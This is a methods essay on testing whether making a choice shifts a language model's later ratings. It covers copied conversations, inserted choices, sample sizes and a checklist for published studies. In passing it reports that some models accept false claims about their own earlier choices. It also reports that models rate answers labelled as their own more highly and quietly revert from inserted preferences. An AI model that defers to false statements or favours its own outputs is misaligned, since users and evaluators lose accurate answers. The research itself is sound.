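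### Three explanations

A model may change its answers after a choice just because it continues text in a way that fits what came before. Once the conversation contains "I prefer the lamp", praise for the lamp becomes a more likely continuation. In its simplest form, this explanation predicts the same effect whoever made the choice, as long as the choice is visible to the model.

Another possibility is that the model imitates human writing. Its training text contains many examples of people defending what they chose and finding fault with what they gave up. The model may reproduce this pattern when the conversation presents it as the chooser. Its ratings should then depend on who is presented as the chooser, even if that is false. If the conversation says someone else chose the lamp, the model's own rating of the lamp should not rise, though its prediction of that person's rating should.

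*Kernels of Selfhood* suggests that GPT-4o interprets its own choices in relation to something that functions like a self. This explanation overlaps with imitation, because Lehr and colleagues think the model probably acquired the pattern from human language. The two explanations make different predictions only if the self-related process can detect which output the model actually produced, regardless of how the output is labelled in the conversation.

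| Explanation | No record of the choice | Model's choice visible | Model's choice credited to someone else | Someone else's choice credited to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with visible text | No effect | Effect | Effect | Effect |
| Imitation of human writing | No effect | Effect | Little or no effect | Effect |
| Process that recognises the model's own output | No effect | Effect | Effect | Little or no effect |

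All three predict no effect in a fresh context, so a null result there cannot help decide between them. A positive result would more likely mean that a record of the earlier choice had reached the new context, which is why Lehr and colleagues turned off the ChatGPT feature that carries information between conversations.

Tests that credit the choice to someone else are more useful. Gemma showed no attachment to a visible answer when the prompt credited it to another model. This is evidence against simple consistency with visible text and against a process that recognises the model's own output. It fits imitation, or a self-related process that relies on what the conversation says about who made the choice. The larger gap after "chosen by you" also fits these two explanations.

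The essay experiments seem to conflict with this, because ratings of Putin followed the essay even when the user had supplied it. The difference may be that a 600-word essay contains arguments and a favourable or unfavourable tone, which can influence a rating whoever wrote it. The letter "b" contains neither, so it may influence the model only as a record of its own answer. Both effects could have occurred in *Kernels of Selfhood*, with the essay's content producing most of the shift and the apparent choice adding to it.

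Models do not always imitate people, however. Matyas and colleagues put characters played by Gemma 2, a 2024 model, through two classic experiments besides Brehm's. In one, characters turned pegs on a board for half an hour and were then offered $5 to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable. Characters without a built-in psychological theory showed no attitude change in either experiment, although people have written a lot about such situations. Gemma 2 may be less prone to attitude change than GPT-4o, or the role-play may have suppressed it.

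### Telling a model that it chose the other option

The last column of the table requires a trick like the one played by Johansson and colleagues, who gave people the photograph of the face they had rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapts it for 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose between the two chatbot replies in each of 200 pairs, at temperature 0. In one condition, the next message calmly stated that the model had preferred the reply it had rejected. In another, the message described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider. In the control, it described the choice correctly without pressure.

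The design avoids the artefact because all three conditions use the same pairs and differ only in what the user says after the choice. But the model's real choice remains in the conversation, whereas Johansson and colleagues' participants had no written record to check. A model that goes along with the false statement may not have checked the record, or it may be deferring to the user. Deference is plausible because, in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, even with its first answer hidden. The open-pressure condition helps show how readily each model gives way, but a model might accept a calmly stated error and still resist an argument.

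Johansson and colleagues could also ask people to choose again later, to see whether the false choice had changed their preferences. For a language model, the same test has to keep the false statement in the conversation, because it would not carry over to a fresh context.

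## How should a study that asks a model to choose and then rate be designed?

Because a conversation with a language model is text, a researcher can edit it, or copy it and continue the copies in different ways. Nobody could run such experiments on people. If the model's weights are fixed, two copies start from exactly the same state, as *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* points out, whereas Brehm could only compare different students.

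She can also hide earlier answers from the model, as Kumaran and colleagues did. In one experiment in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, the researchers kept the model's earlier ratings in the conversation but left out its earlier gambles, so that old decisions couldn't influence new ones. Finally, she can write a choice into the conversation that the model never made, picking the option at random.

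### Ratings and choices in fresh contexts

The simplest design collects every rating and choice in a fresh context. The researcher first has the model rate each option several times. She then has it choose between the options in each pair, shown in both orders, and finally repeats the ratings with the same wording. She can use these data to estimate the rating noise, the choice noise and how closely the ratings agree with the choices. If she picks pairs with close first ratings and sorts the options into chosen and rejected, she can also measure the false spread for that model directly.

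A researcher using this design can't estimate a choice effect, because the model never sees a choice when it gives a rating. The design also requires the contexts to be truly separate. Some chat products carry notes from one conversation into the next, and a company may update a model, or train it on the collected answers, between the first ratings and the second. Using the programming interface with a fixed, dated version of the model avoids most of these problems.

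The researcher can also check for carryover by varying when the choices are collected. If the contexts are independent, the average spread should be the same whether the choices come between the two sets of ratings or after both. A reliable difference would mean that something had carried over or that the model had changed.

### Two orders on copies of one conversation

To detect a choice effect, the researcher has to leave the choice in the conversation. She can adapt Chen and Risen's control group by using copies of one conversation in place of two groups of people:

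1. The model rates a set of options, and the researcher picks two with close ratings.
2. She copies the conversation. In the main copy, the model chooses between the two options and within a few unrelated filler pairs. In the control copy, it makes the same number of choices, all within filler pairs.
3. In both copies, the model rates the options again in answer to the same prompt.
4. In the control copy, the model now chooses between the two options.

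Subtracting the spread in the control copy from the spread in the main copy, and averaging over many pairs, gives an estimate of the choice effect. The fillers serve the same purpose as in Chen and Risen's experiment. Each copy should contain only one critical pair, because a choice might also affect the ratings of other options.

Step 4 is a weak point because the model can see its second ratings when it makes the control choice and may choose to match them, which would inflate the control's spread. With copies, the researcher can drop this step and sort the options in both conversations by the main copy's choice. If choosing has no effect, then whatever the model chose, the second ratings have the same expected gap in both copies, so the two spreads are equal on average.

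The model can also see its first ratings when it rates again, and it may repeat them. If it did so in four answers out of five, a choice effect of 0.2 points would shrink to 0.04. The researcher can replace the first ratings with a placeholder in both copies, or collect them in fresh contexts and begin the shared conversation with the choice.

Another difference between the copies is harder to remove. In the main copy, but not in the control copy, the model compares the two options directly before rating them again. That comparison could itself change the ratings, a problem that Selinger and Tapp raised for people.

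### A choice written into the conversation

An assigned choice avoids this difference. The researcher writes a question that offers a lamp as A and a radio as B, then writes the model's reply herself, as "A" in one copy of the conversation and "B" in the other. The model then rates both options in each copy, and she compares the rating gap, A minus B, between the copies.

The difference between the gaps is twice the choice effect, because the written reply is the lamp in one copy and the radio in the other. The model's existing preference cancels out because it is the same in both copies. Any benefit from comparing the options also cancels out, because both copies contain the same question. The researcher needs first ratings only to find close pairs.

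The researcher can also let the model make the choice itself. At a temperature above 0, she asks the same question in many copies of one conversation and compares those where the model answered "A" with those where it answered "B". The copies were identical until the answer, so chance alone determined which answer each one contains. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* used this method when the model chose a numbered option. This method requires no false replies, but the model must give both answers reasonably often. If it answers "A" 95 percent of the time, 20 copies will contain only one "B" on average. The model must also answer with only a letter, because if it explains itself first, the copies will contain different arguments as well as different choices.

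The main weakness of writing the model's choice for it is that the model may not accept that choice. *Aligning to Illusions* told 15 models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine accepted this false statement at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time. The models could still see their real choice and their reasons for it. When the first answer contained no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, though six models still almost always objected.

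Replacing the choice itself removes this contradiction, but the model may still notice the replacement. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some recent models can recognise an inserted preference as not their own, and that models often return to their usual answer without saying so. After the model has given its ratings, the researcher can ask it whether the choice was its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) similarly asked Llama 3.1 70B whether researchers had written the start of its reply.

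Deleting the conversations in which the model disowns the choice would reintroduce the artefact. Suppose that choosing has no effect, and that the model favours A by one point in half the pairs and B by one point in the other half. Suppose also that it disowns 30 percent of the choices that go against its preference and none of the others. If the researcher deletes the disowned choices, A's average rating will be 0.18 higher than B's when the reply is "A" and 0.18 lower when it is "B", and she will report a choice effect of 0.18 that doesn't exist.

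Keeping every conversation only makes a real effect look smaller. In this example the model disowns 15 percent of the assigned choices, so an effect of 0.20 would shrink to 0.17 if those choices had no influence. She could also delete both copies of a pair whenever the model objects in either, but the result would then apply only to pairs where it accepts both choices. *Aligning to Illusions* found that models accept a false choice more readily when their own preference was weak, so close pairs suit this design best.

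### The same choice credited to another model

If an assigned choice changes the ratings, the cause could be that the model appears to have made the choice, or only that the text singles out one option. To separate these explanations, the researcher adds two more copies, in which the prompt says that another model answered "A" or "B". She calculates the difference between the rating gap after "A" and the gap after "B", once for the choices presented as the model's own and once for those attributed to the other model. She then subtracts the second difference from the first. The result is the part of the effect that depends on presenting the choice as the model's own.

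Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, used this kind of comparison when they asked models to rate the reliability of an answer from 1 to 7, with prompts that differed only in the line naming the answer's author. Averaged over 40 model versions, the same text scored 0.105 points higher when the prompt attributed it to the model doing the rating than when it attributed it to another model (95 percent interval 0.058 to 0.157).

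They also tested answers with no named author. Labelling an answer as the model's own raised its rating by 0.058 points compared with no label, and labelling it as the other model's lowered it by 0.047, though the second difference could be due to chance. Without unlabelled answers, a researcher can't tell whether a model favours its own answers or marks down those of others. The labels made no visible difference to another task, in which the 34 versions in that comparison corrected every wrong answer, whoever had supposedly written it.

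This design has a weakness, because another model's choice can act as advice. If a model raises its rating of the lamp because another model recommended it, and raises it by the same amount after choosing the lamp on its own, subtracting one effect from the other gives zero even though both are real. The researcher should therefore report each effect as well as the difference between them.

### How many pairs does the test need?

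Suppose the rating noise has a standard deviation of 1, and an assigned choice moves the gap by 0.2 points towards the option it names. If the gap for a pair would otherwise be g, it averages g + 0.2 when the assigned reply is "A" and g − 0.2 when it is "B". The difference between these two gaps, or the contrast, averages 0.4 whatever g is.

Each contrast uses four ratings, two from each copy. Their variances add up to 4, so the contrast has a standard deviation of 2. With n pairs, the standard error of the average contrast is 2/√n. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual .05 level, the expected contrast should be about 2.8 standard errors:

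0.4 = 2.8 × 2/√n, so √n = 14 and n = 196.

If the researcher averages ten ratings of each option in each copy, the variance falls from 4 to 0.4, and she needs about 20 pairs. More generally, the number of pairs she needs, n, is about 7.84s²/(ke²), where s is the standard deviation of the rating noise, k is the number of ratings she averages and e is the choice effect.

| Choice effect on the gap | Pairs needed, one rating | Pairs needed, ten ratings averaged |
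|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 784 | 78 |
| 0.2 | 196 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 87 | 9 |

(The smallest studies need two or three pairs more, because the formula treats the noise as known.)

These numbers are low because the researcher copies the conversation. If she made only one copy per pair and assigned the choice at random, the model's existing preferences would no longer cancel within each pair. She would then need about 1,960 pairs to detect an effect of 0.2, for randomly drawn pairs in the normal model, where the true gap has a variance of 8. Comparing a main copy with a control copy takes about 784 pairs if she sorts both by the same choice, because the choice moves the gap in only one of them. Testing whether the effect depends on who made the choice takes 392 pairs if another model's choice has no effect, and 1,568 if it has half the effect of the model's own.

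Averaging repeated ratings reduces the number of pairs a study needs, but not the total number of ratings. With one rating each, 196 pairs require 784 ratings, while 20 pairs with ten ratings each require 800. The two studies are equally good only if the choice effect is the same for every pair. Suppose the effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.3, around the same average of 0.2. The study with 196 pairs still has a 76 percent chance of detecting the average effect, but the study with 20 pairs has only about a 54 percent chance. Using more pairs is therefore safer for the same number of ratings.

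The effect could easily vary from pair to pair. A model may have several rankings of the same options, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, and an assigned choice might lead it to follow a ranking that fits that choice. Its ratings would then change only for pairs on which the rankings disagree.

### Which designs have researchers used?

Researchers have collected ratings and choices about the same outcomes in separate prompts, as in the study by Ren and colleagues. The other three designs remain proposals where a model's preferences are concerned. No published study appears to have tested whether a model rates two options differently after a randomly assigned choice between them, or to have used copied conversations for a rate-rate-choose control. Several experiments come close:

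| Proposed design | Closest experiment | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two orders on copies | Matyas and colleagues had simulated people rate, choose and rate again | A control with the choice after both ratings |
| Assigned choice | Wang and colleagues inserted a preference and asked for a final choice | Ratings of the two options |
| Choice credited to another model | Kumaran and colleagues changed the source of a factual answer, and Satla and Nagaraj had models rate answers under different labels | Options that the model values |

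*Kernels of Selfhood* is another near miss, because GPT-4o's apparent choice was between two essays and its ratings were of Putin.

### A checklist for published studies

When a study reports that choosing changed a model's ratings, these questions help to identify other explanations:

1. Did the researchers measure a change? If not, the free-choice artefact can't arise.
2. Did they pick pairs with close first ratings? That invites the artefact if they also sorted the options by choice.
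3. What decided which option counted as chosen? If the model did, there should be a control that separates its existing preference from the effect of choosing.
4. What could the model see when it gave the second rating? Look for both the choice and the first ratings.
5. Did the conditions differ only in the choice? A change in tone, length or answer format can also change the ratings.
6. Did the researchers vary the order of the options? In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, position determined 42 percent of choices between options of equal value, 14 percent of choices with a trade-off and none of those where one option was plainly better.
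7. Did they discard any answers? Deleting refusals or disowned choices can make the remaining groups differ in what the model already preferred.
8. How many different pairs did they test? A thousand conversations about one pair give a precise answer about that pair only.

Izuma and Murayama also recommend simulating the experiment before running it. If the analysis finds an effect even when the simulated preferences never change, the design is faulty.

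The December 2025 study by Zhuang and colleagues fails on the third question because the researchers sorted the descriptions of neutral features by the model's own choice. They drew new features for the five invented candidates in every trial, so no candidate had a lasting advantage, but the problem remains within each trial.

The researchers assigned the labels "chosen" and "rejected" at random in their training examples, so these examples contained the missing control. If they had first given the examples to an untrained model and compared its descriptions under the two labels, they could have measured the effect of the label separately from the model's existing opinion of the feature.
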